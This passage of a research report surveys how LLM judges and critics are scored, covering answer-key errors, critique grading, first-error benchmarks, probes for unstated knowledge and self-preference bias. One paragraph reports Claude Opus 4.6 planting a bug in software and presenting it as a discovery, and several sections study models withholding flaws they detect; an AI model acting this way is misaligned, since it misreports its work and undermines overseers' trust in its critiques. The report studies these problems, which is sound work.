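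Memorized questions are harder to detect. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, and a model may have seen their solutions in training. If so, it can give the right answer from memory and reject wrong ones without following their reasoning. Since this can raise both scores, the gap between them could widen or narrow. One check is to change the numbers in each problem, work out the new answers and measure the gap again. Another is to use new questions, although Gupta and colleagues point out that a recent publication date doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen them.

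Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, but the key marks three of those correct answers as wrong. The key then counts eight wrong answers, and a perfect judge rejects only five of them. Its measured rejection rate is 62.5 percent and its balanced accuracy 81 percent. A few such errors distort the results more for better models, because they make up a larger share of the model's apparent mistakes.

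People should therefore recheck the questions on which the judge and the key disagree. They should also recheck a random sample of the others, since rechecking only the disagreements can correct errors that lower the judge's score but not those that raise it. The decisions of any program or model that compares answers with the key need the same checks. Gupta and colleagues could check 72 of their 105 accepted answers by matching them directly to the multiple-choice options, and their grader was right on all of them. The other 33 were worded too freely for this check, so the true accuracy of the accepted answers could be somewhat higher or lower than 87.6 percent.

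## Scoring a critique

A program can count a judge's correct verdicts, but a critique is free text, and two good critiques of the same answer may not share a sentence. McAleese and colleagues give an example from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained to critique code. The task is to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". The code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT writes that this is insecure because a file in another directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would pass the check. It also criticizes the function for opening files only for reading, although the task doesn't mention writing.

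The comment about directory names describes a real flaw that defeats the purpose of the function, while the complaint about reading is a quibble. Critics also invent flaws. In another of the paper's examples, at least one of CriticGPT's comments on encryption code describes a bug that isn't there. A good score therefore has to reflect whether the flaw is real, how much it matters, and whether the critic leaves sound answers alone.

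### A critic that always objects

Suppose a test contains 50 flawed solutions. Critic A objects to every solution and names the real flaw in 25 of them. Critic B objects only when it finds something specific and names the real flaw in 20. A scores 50 percent and B scores 40 percent. If we add 50 sound solutions, A objects to all of them and B objects to two. A then handles 25 of the 100 solutions correctly, and B handles 68.

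In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to find the first wrong step in solutions to math problems, or to state that there was none. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B found the first wrong step in 44.4 percent of the flawed solutions, and Llama-3-70B found it in 35.7 percent. But the 8B model correctly accepted only 6.2 percent of the sound solutions, compared with 96.9 percent for the 70B model.

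Zheng and colleagues combine the two rates, a and b, into their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a+b), which is low whenever either rate is low. The smaller model scores 10.9 and the larger one 52.2. An ordinary average would have given the smaller model 25. They call this score F1, though F1 usually means the harmonic mean of two other rates, described below. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this definition.

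Including a few sound answers isn't enough if the score gives them little weight. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of puzzle solutions for most of its tests, and 85 percent of their final answers are wrong. It also tests whether models can tell right final answers from wrong ones, using a score that weights each kind by how often it occurs. A model that called every answer wrong would score 78. GPT-3.5-Turbo and PaLM 2, a Google model, scored lower than that on most of the tasks, whichever way the researchers asked.

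### Two benchmarks called CriticBench

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called CriticBench, which covers mathematics, code completion and question answering. *CriticBench* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different benchmark, with answers from eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA 2. In both, the model being tested writes an analysis of an answer and gives a verdict, and its critique score depends on whether the verdict is right.

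*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) reports that random guessing scores 50.8 and GPT-4 scores 78.75 on the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. In this report's terms, both scores measure judging, so they don't show how often GPT-4 could explain what was wrong with an answer.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduate students read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B wrote for the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. The verdict was right in 81.3 percent of cases, but in almost a third of those (26 percent of all cases) the analysis was poor, for example because it missed the actual error or objected to a correct step.

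This check is less reliable when the verdict was wrong. In those cases, the students marked a critique as poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict, so a critique that approved every step of a wrong solution and then called it correct would count as good. Tang and colleagues report that 14.6 percent of the critiques were good despite a wrong verdict, which is probably too high.

### Asking people to rate critiques

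McAleese and colleagues showed contractors four critiques of the same code without telling them who or what wrote each one. The contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it missed a serious problem, contained a nitpick or contained an invented problem. They also gave each critique an overall rating. The researchers compared overall ratings only within each set of four, because people rate more consistently within a set than across separate tasks.

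The 63 percent preference for CriticGPT over human critics reported earlier comes from these ratings and applies to code in which an earlier reviewer had found a naturally occurring error. On bugs that contractors had inserted, the preference was over 80 percent, so a single figure for how CriticGPT compares with people would be misleading. The published interval for the 63 percent figure, 60.5 to 65.1 percent, is a 69 percent confidence interval. The usual 95 percent interval would run from about 58 to 67 percent.

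Overall ratings are also noisy. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, particularly on ordinary answers with no known bug. They agreed more when the researchers gave them a description of an inserted bug. They also usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

Rating missed and invented problems separately revealed a trade-off that an overall rating would hide. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, but also to include a quibble or an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. Raising the bonus produced critiques that missed fewer problems but invented more. The researchers don't know which balance would be best for training other models, and they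 consider CriticGPT's rate of invented bugs still quite high.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without the rate of invented flaws. One critic may catch more bugs than another just because it writes more comments. It would be fairer to adjust the critics until they invent flaws equally often, then compare how many real flaws they catch.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. However, raters preferred these combined critiques to purely human ones 60.4 percent of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's own.

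Ratings are hard to avoid when a question has no accepted answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rate critiques of arguments from 0 to 1, mainly by how much of a problem they pose for the argument. A critique that poses a significant problem gets 0.5, and one that refutes the argument gets 1. Good writing might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation surrounded by confused and mistaken text might get only 0.5. The scale therefore mixes severity with clarity, whereas the 2022 experiment used the severity of critiques to choose between answers.

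### Locating the first wrong step

If a solution consists of numbered steps, a critic can give the number of the first wrong one, and a program can check that number. Researchers use the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution calculates x = 2 when it should be 3, everything after that may follow correctly from the wrong value.

Tyen and colleagues built the BIG-Bench Mistake test from 2,186 solutions that PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzles. People without special expertise marked the first mistake in solutions to four kinds, with almost perfect agreement, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9 percent of the time.

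That score came from asking GPT-4 about each step separately. Asking once about the whole solution gave 39.8 percent. However, models accepted fewer of the solutions without mistakes when asked step by step. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each additional question is another chance for the model to wrongly report a mistake.

Newer models do much better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports results on the same test for several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. The table shows accuracy in percent. The GPT-4 column shows its best result for each task from Tyen and colleagues, who tried up to three ways of asking.

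| Task | GPT-4, asked once | GPT-4, best way of asking | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 44.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |

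Von Recum and colleagues compare the reasoning models with GPT-4's results from being asked once, which overstates the progress on some tasks. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step, it tracked shuffled objects almost as well as o3. But on arithmetic and brackets, o3 did far better than GPT-4's best results. Of the two versions of Qwen3-30B, which are the same size, the one trained to reason did much better on three tasks and about the same on the other two. Since o3 dates from 2025, the best current models probably score higher.

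Marking mathematics takes more expertise. To build their benchmark of 3,400 solutions, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge and gave them reference solutions to compare with. They asked up to five annotators about each solution and kept it only if three agreed on the first wrong step, which led them to discard about 30 percent. This made the labels more reliable, but it may also have removed many of the errors that are hardest to locate.

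The average F1 was 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for the reasoning model o1-mini, both released in 2024. The results also show that a correct final answer can be a poor sign that a solution is sound. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems.

A model can name the right step for the wrong reason, so someone still has to read its explanation to check the critique. It may also guess. The flawed GSM8K solutions have about five steps on average, so a random choice would be right roughly one time in five. The score also treats a missing justification the same as a calculation error that ruins the result.

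### Matching a planted flaw

When a flaw is planted, raters know what a critique should mention. The contractors who inserted bugs for McAleese and colleagues also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Other contractors later rated whether new critiques mentioned the bug, and they agreed with each other more on this than on any other question.

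Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing fewer comments. The reviewers also sometimes didn't know a particular library, and some bugs were hard to find. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would beat the best human reviewers.

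Inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural errors in the test, and harder for people to catch. But the natural errors were skewed toward easy ones, because a person had already found each one. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned not to report many kinds of errors that were rare among them. A high score on inserted bugs may therefore be weak evidence that a model can catch the mistakes models usually make.

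Scoring a critique by whether it matches a known flaw also gives no credit for finding a real flaw that nobody planted. To look for such flaws, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent received similarly poor ratings.

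Selection may explain some of this difference, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Some reviewers could also have believed flaws that CriticGPT invented. Even so, the experiment suggests that CriticGPT found problems people had overlooked, mostly on tasks other than code.

A harder test is whether the critiques help someone choose the right answer, as in the 2022 experiment. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. An early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them choose. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique of each solution, so a critic with more attempts might have done better.

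Where an answer has several flaws, researchers can compare a critique with a checklist. In *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 turns human feedback into a list of points, extracts the claims from a model's critique and matches each claim to at most one point. The score is

F1 = 2M/(a + h),

where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims and h is the number of points on the human list. If a critique makes four claims and three fully match a list of four points, it scores 6/8, or 0.75. If it adds four unrelated claims, it scores 6/12, or 0.5. This is the more common meaning of F1. It combines precision, the share of claims that match, with recall, the share of points found. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) has a model report both rates as well as F1, which makes it easier to see whether a low score comes from missed flaws or extra claims.

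The checklist penalises both long lists of complaints and correct points that the human missed. Someone has to check the unmatched claims to tell the two apart. The grading model may also introduce errors. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), which tests critiques of answers about images, reports that GPT-4.1 tends to give higher scores to longer and more elaborate critiques. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides reference critiques to make GPT-4's grades more reliable, but the grades still need checking against people's.

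### Scoring by the correction

Tang and colleagues score critiques by the corrections they lead to, rather than by grading their text. They give a model a problem and a solution, have it critique each step and write a corrected solution, and count how often the final answer is right. Their test contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. About half are correct, so leaving every solution unchanged scores about 50 percent. Useful critiques should raise the score, and false objections to correct solutions should lower it.

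A model can get the right answer without using its critique, so its score may not reflect the quality of the critique. Suppose 50 of 100 solutions are correct. One critic writes "step 2 is wrong" under all of them, ignores what it has written and solves each problem from scratch. If it can solve 70 of the problems, it scores 70 percent, a gain of 20 points. Another critic recognises all 50 correct solutions and repairs 15 of the wrong ones by finding the actual error, but scores only 65 percent.

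The published results show how much this could matter. The table gives each model's average score, in percent, when it solved the problems itself and when it critiqued and corrected another model's solutions.

| Model | Solving from scratch | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 57.2 |
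| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 65.6 |

Tang and colleagues report gains of 5.1 to 15.6 points over the 50 percent baseline. But four of the six models, all from 2024, would have done better by ignoring the solutions they were given and solving the problems from scratch. Qwen2.5-Math gained 8.7 points by critiquing and correcting the solutions, and would have gained 17.6 from scratch.

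The researchers tried to rule out this shortcut with a second model that checked whether the critic wrote its critique first and then corrected the errors it had named. In a manual review of 100 critiques, 98 percent followed the required format, so they left the automatic check out of the final procedure. But following the format doesn't show that the correction depended on the critique. A reasoning model such as o1-mini could solve the problem first and then write a critique to fit its solution.

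The same paper had models critique and correct their own solutions. Five of the six got worse on average, by 1.8 to 5.1 points, while o1-mini improved by 3.3. That improvement came from two sets of questions, ARC and College Math, where o1-mini's original scores were almost 20 points or more below every other model's. Such low scores are strange for the model that did best on the Olympiad problems, and o1-mini may have failed to give its answers in the expected format. On the other six sets, it lost 2.9 points on average.

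Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the first mistake in its solution was and had it rewrite the solution from that step. On the object-tracking puzzles, this corrected 43.9 percent of the wrong answers, while starting from a randomly chosen step corrected 20.4 percent. A random choice sometimes hits the right step, but part of that improvement probably came from trying again.

Researchers can measure what a critique contributes by having a separate model correct the answer with and without the critique, then comparing the results. Using the same correcting model for every critic also makes the critics easier to compare. This model should be good enough to act on a correct objection, but if it can already solve nearly every problem by itself, even an excellent critique will barely change the score.

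## Testing whether a model knows of flaws it does not state

A model that rejects an answer but writes no valid critique of it may have information about the flaw that it doesn't state. Saunders and colleagues cautiously drew this conclusion when their models chose better summaries by judging them directly than by critiquing them.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model rejects flawed answers more often than sound ones.
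2. For some of the flawed answers it rejects, it gives no valid critique.
3. It therefore knows of flaws that it cannot or does not put into words.

Here, a model "knows" of a flaw if it has information that separates the flawed answer from a sound one. Even with this limited definition, concluding that a model knows of a flaw it does not state requires two further assumptions. The first is that the model rejects the answer because of the flaw itself, rather than because of something that often accompanies flaws. The second is that the critique is missing because of the model, rather than because of chance or a rater's mistake.

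### Counting answer by answer

Average scores can't establish the second premise, because they don't show whether the model rejected and critiqued the same answers. Suppose a model judges and critiques 100 flawed answers. It rejects 80, writes a valid critique of 60, and does both for 45.

| | Valid critique | No valid critique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Accepted | 15 | 5 | 20 |
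| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The average gap is 20 points, but the model rejected 35 answers without writing a valid critique. The gap is smaller because the model also wrote valid critiques of 15 answers that it accepted, and 35 − 15 = 20. With the same two averages, the number of rejected answers without a valid critique could be anywhere from 20 to 40. Even a gap of zero wouldn't rule out unstated flaws, since the two counts can cancel out.

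The table also suggests that the judge and the critic use different information. If rejecting an answer were unrelated to being able to critique it, we would expect 80 percent of the 60 critiqued answers, or 48, to be rejected, and 45 were. If the judge rejected answers because it had found the flaw, the overlap should be much larger.

Some of the 80 rejections may be lucky. Suppose the model also rejects 30 of 100 sound answers. A simple correction assumes that the judge recognises the flaw in a share k of the flawed answers and rejects the rest at the same 30 percent rate:

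k + 0.3(1 − k) = 0.8, so k = 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71.

About 71 rejections are then informed and 9 are lucky guesses. Even if all the lucky guesses are among the 35 answers without a valid critique, about 26 informed rejections still lack one. Subtracting 30 from 80 would overcorrect, because the judge guesses only about answers whose flaw it doesn't recognise.

The correction is rough because it assumes that a judge either recognises a flaw or guesses, when the judge may have varying degrees of confidence that an answer is flawed. Researchers who have the judge's scores can check directly whether it scored the 35 answers worse than sound answers to the same questions.

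A critique can also be right by chance, since a general remark like "The answer leaves out an important detail" is true of many flawed summaries. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by comparing each critique with the flaw in a different answer. If 10 of 100 mismatched pairs still count as valid, the same correction gives (60 − 10)/90, or about 56 informed critiques per 100 instead of 60.

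### Why the model rejected the answer

A judge can do better than chance by using a cue that tends to accompany flaws, such as the writing style of a careless labeler. A good way to test for this is to repair the flaw and change nothing else. For example, if the judge rejects a summary that doesn't mention the story is set in Minecraft, researchers can add that fact. If the judge then accepts the summary, the omission probably caused the rejection. To check whether the judge was only responding to the extra words, researchers can make an edit of the same length that leaves the flaw in place.

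The difficulty of the question is another possible cue, and comparing answers to the same question again removes it.

The judge may instead have solved the problem itself and got a different result. That would give it good evidence that the answer is wrong, which it could share by giving the result it expected. But it may never have worked out which step was wrong. A rejection without a critique is therefore better evidence that the model knows *that* an answer is flawed than that it knows *what* the flaw is.

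### Why the critique is missing

One attempt may be too few. If each attempt at critiquing one of the 35 answers had an independent 20 percent chance of success, eight attempts per answer would produce at least one valid critique for 83 percent of the answers, leaving about six without one. In the 2022 experiment, eight critiques narrowed the gap on summaries but apparently didn't close it. More attempts also give a critic more chances to succeed by luck, so the check with mismatched pairs needs the same number of attempts.

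Weak training in critique is another possible explanation. The 2022 models had trained on fewer critiques than judgements, and people found the best model's critiques helpful substantially less often than those written by humans. To measure how much this matters, researchers could keep the judging examples fixed and gradually add critiques to the training set. If the gap keeps shrinking, much of the original gap came from too little critique training.

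Raters can also dismiss a valid critique because they don't understand it. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People would label the vulnerable code as sound, so a judge trained on their labels would accept it. A critic might still describe the vulnerability in a way that people could confirm. That critique would contain more information than the judge's verdict, but a hurried rater might mark it wrong.

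Using experts or planted flaws makes such mistakes less likely. Saunders and colleagues also suggest having more knowledgeable people label the answers for the judge, while less knowledgeable people evaluate the same answers using critiques. This would be closer to how people would use a critic in practice. However, a gap could then appear if the readers have trouble following critiques, as well as if the model has trouble writing them.

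### Cannot or does not

A model that can't describe a flaw may write the same useless critique as a model whose training discourages it from doing so. Sampling many critiques is the easiest way to start telling these cases apart. If even a few critiques mention the flaw, the model can describe it. If none do, that is evidence that it can't, but a different request might still succeed.

Researchers can also change the model's incentives by presenting the answer as a stranger's work, or by telling the model that it will get credit for each real flaw and lose credit for each invented one. If this alone brings out valid critiques, the model was already able to write them. But a request that strongly hints at a flaw also gives the model information, so researchers should make the same request about sound answers and count the false objections.

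Researchers can also test this by training the model to critique one kind of flaw. If its critiques of other kinds quickly improve while its judgement stays the same, the training probably helped it express information it already had. If its judgement improves too, the training may have taught it to find flaws. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too short or poorly designed.

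None of these tests directly shows what information the model had when it wrote the critique. To find that out, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers it computes between reading the input and producing the output.

### A signal of correctness inside the model

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. The probes predicted correctness best from the activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

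In a test of Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe of the model's activations at the answer predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model whether its answer was correct gave 0.66, or 0.74 in a version that focused on the exact answer. However, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect how likely the model is to get the question right, rather than whether a particular answer contains a flaw.

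Choosing between answers to the same question is a better test. When Orgad and colleagues used the probe to pick one of 30 sampled answers, accuracy improved on all three tasks. Some of the largest gains, 30 to 40 points, came on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. Comparing the probe with a majority vote overstates these gains, because the researchers defined this group as questions where the majority answer was wrong. The gains on questions where right and wrong answers were about equally common are more convincing.

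The probes rarely worked better on a new kind of task than a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities, although they transferred between some similar tasks. A probe that works on trivia therefore may not detect unstated flaws in summaries or code.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) was designed to compare answers to the same question. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. This is the same as *a* in the best-of-2 formula, except that a tie counts as a failure. Knowledge is "hidden" if a score based on the model's activations ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

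The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. It then compared a probe with three scores based on the model's outputs. Two used the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the third, P(True), was the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked.

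One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". It ranked five of the eight pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, so a judge that required a probe score of at least 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

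Across all the questions, the probe measured on average 40 percent more knowledge than the best output-based score. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. P(True) did better than the generation probabilities in every case, so asking the models for a verdict revealed some knowledge that they failed to express when generating answers.

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on labelled examples drawn from a training set of about 2,000 questions, while P(True) came from a prompt without such training. If the model received the same training in giving verdicts, those verdicts might reflect some of the hidden knowledge. Comparing a well-trained judge with a poorly trained critic raises the same problem.

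For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A useful critique of a short factual answer would often just give the right name, so this result comes close to a case where a model recognises a correction it can't state.

This result is more surprising if each question had many different wrong answers. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56 percent of the questions, so the probe succeeded on about a sixth of those. Random ranking would do as well if each of those questions had only five different wrong answers, but would succeed only about 1 percent of the time if each had 100. Questions about spouses and authors probably had far more than five, but the number matters for anyone who repeats the test.

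The practical benefit was small. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave the right answer 23.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for choosing the most common answer. When the right answer was added to the sets that lacked it, the probe chose correctly 32.0 percent of the time.

### Information a model can put into words

A probe shows that activations contain information, but not whether the model could use that information in a critique. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They estimate how each pattern of activation affects, on average across many texts, the model's chance of writing a given word now or later. This lets them list the words the model is ready to use at a given moment, even if it never writes them. Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace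 in language models* (2026), compares information the model can use in this way to a shopping plan, which people can describe, and its other information to the brain activity that adjusts their posture, which they can't.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of the concept into a part linked to words and a remainder, then swapped one part at a time for the matching part of another concept's representation. Swapping the part linked to words moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5 percent, although the remainder contained about 93 percent of the variation in the representation. A probe that reads all the activations may therefore find information that has almost no direct influence on what the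 model can report.

Some judgements seem to depend very little on a model's word-linked representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage containing a French sentence and replaced the word-linked representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the passage switched languages. The test covered only eight passages, but a broader experiment also suggests this. Suppressing the most active word-linked patterns barely affected judgements of whether a sentence was acceptable English, but made summarising and multi-step reasoning much worse.

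This is a plausible mechanism for unstated knowledge, since a model could detect that something is wrong using information that it can't readily name. But a different question can make that information available. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, although no numbers appeared among the words it was ready to use. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. Similarly, a model might leave a flaw out of a general critique but identify it when asked about it specifically.

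In other examples, the model seems able to state a flaw but does not. The researchers made the model begin its reply by choosing an option it had previously rejected, for instance on whether to improve animal welfare or keep food costs low. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" became prominent among the words it was ready to use, yet in 88 percent of cases it went on to argue for that option. When they made it begin with a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, it argued for the error only 3 percent of the time.

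In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a piece of software, then decided to add one and present it as a discovery, though it wavered between doing so and searching again. "Fake" appeared among the words it was ready to use before it wrote any word related to deception. This is a single transcript, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and "fake" is far from a full critique. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss a flaw that takes a phrase to describe.

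None of the three papers compares a model's verdicts on flawed answers with its written critiques of them. That comparison could start with the 35 answers in the table. If the model had the word for the flaw available but left it out of the critique, it probably could have named the flaw. If only a probe detected the flaw, it is more likely that the model could not name it, although the probe might have learned to use a cue that the model does not.

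### The gap as a measure of understanding values

*Measuring Value Understanding in Language Models through Discriminator-Critique Gap* (Zhang, 2023) adapts the gap to test whether models understand human values. The test uses ten values from the Schwartz Value Survey, such as benevolence, achievement and power. GPT-4 wrote questions about them and a standard answer for each value. The tested model answers a question, picks the standard answer that most resembles its own, and explains why its answer reflects that value. GPT-4 then scores the choice ("know what") and the explanation ("know why"), and the gap is the absolute difference between the two scores.

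This differs from the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured, because nobody plants or finds a flaw in the answers, and the explanation gives a reason for recognising a value rather than an objection that someone can check. GPT-4 also supplies the standard answers and the grades, so a model might score well partly because it reasons like GPT-4.

The absolute difference does not show which ability is stronger. Scores of 90 for "know what" and 60 for "know why" give a difference of 30, and so does the reverse. It also does not show how high the scores are, since a model with 20 on both gets zero, the same as a model with 90 on both. Reporting the two scores separately is more informative. Among the five models tested, "know what" improved considerably with scale, while "know why" was high in all of them.

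## Separating self-preference from sound judgement

A model that judges its own answers may show self-preference bias, which means favouring them more than their quality warrants. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones when another model wrote them, but 95 and 50 percent when it wrote them itself. Its balanced accuracy falls from 80 percent on the other model's answers to 72.5 percent on its own. If half the answers in each set are correct, the generation–verification gap shrinks from 25 points to 15.5. The judge can therefore tell correct answers from wrong ones better than the gap measured on its own answers suggests.

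Self-preference doesn't affect every measure. If the judge adds the same bonus to the score of each of its own answers and the user keeps the highest-scoring one, the bonus doesn't change which answer is kept. It matters when the judge accepts or rejects answers one at a time, or compares its own answer with another model's.

When a model compares its own answers with another model's, self-preference can make it look like a better judge than it is. If the stronger of two models is right on 90 percent of the questions that only one of them answers correctly, it can score 90 percent as a judge on those questions by always picking its own answer, without assessing which is correct. A strong model's answers are often the better ones, so a high rate of picking them is not enough to show bias.

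### Counting how often a model picks its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used summaries of 2,000 news articles, half from XSUM and half from CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with those of the other two models and with human ones. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the judge gave to its own summary.

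All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when comparing them with human ones. When two models judged the same pairs, the probabilities they gave to their own summaries added up to more than 100 percent. The total would be exactly 100 percent if the two models agreed about quality, so they can't both have been right.

However, this doesn't show which model was wrong, or whether authorship affected the preference. A model that rates detailed summaries highly will probably write detailed summaries and then prefer them, but it would also prefer equally detailed summaries by anyone else. The pairwise comparison had no human ratings of the summaries, so it can't show how much of the preference reflected their quality.

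Questions with checkable answers help show whether a model has good reason to prefer its own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, with ties allowed. The questions came from MATH500 (500 of the MATH problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). Models that answered more questions correctly picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. They were also more accurate judges, so much of their preference was justified.

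On MATH500 problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.57 percent of the cases where it picked its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86 percent of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it picks its own answer in 95 of those 96 and in 86 percent of the other four. Then it is correct about 96.5 percent of the times it picks its own answer. A judge that always picked its own answer would be correct 96 percent of the time, so the high figure is weak evidence of good judgement.

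Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to pick their own answers when those answers were wrong, especially on MATH500 and MMLU. This could be because stronger models are more biased toward their own answers, but the questions they get wrong are also harder on average, and their wrong answers may be more convincing to any judge.

### Comparing the judge with independent judges

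Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use the majority vote of three other models as a stand-in for the true quality of the answers. They call these models gold judges and define the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, as

DBG = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer − share where the gold judges pick it.

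The test used 500 examples each from AlpacaEval (general requests), a German–English translation set and TruthfulQA. The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3 percent of pairs, while the gold judges picked Qwen's answers in 54.5 percent, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's choices with Llama's instead would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself, because Llama picked Qwen's answers in only 50.0 percent of pairs.

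When Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model had a score of 2.1. They conclude that larger models are less biased. Reasoning models were not clearly less biased than ordinary ones. Of three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary version scored 2.6, and the two reasoning versions scored 4.8 and 0.6.

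The high scores of small models may come from guessing. Let w be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, t the chance that it picks its own answer in those pairs, and f the chance that it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, break the difference down as

bias = (1 − w)f − w(1 − t).

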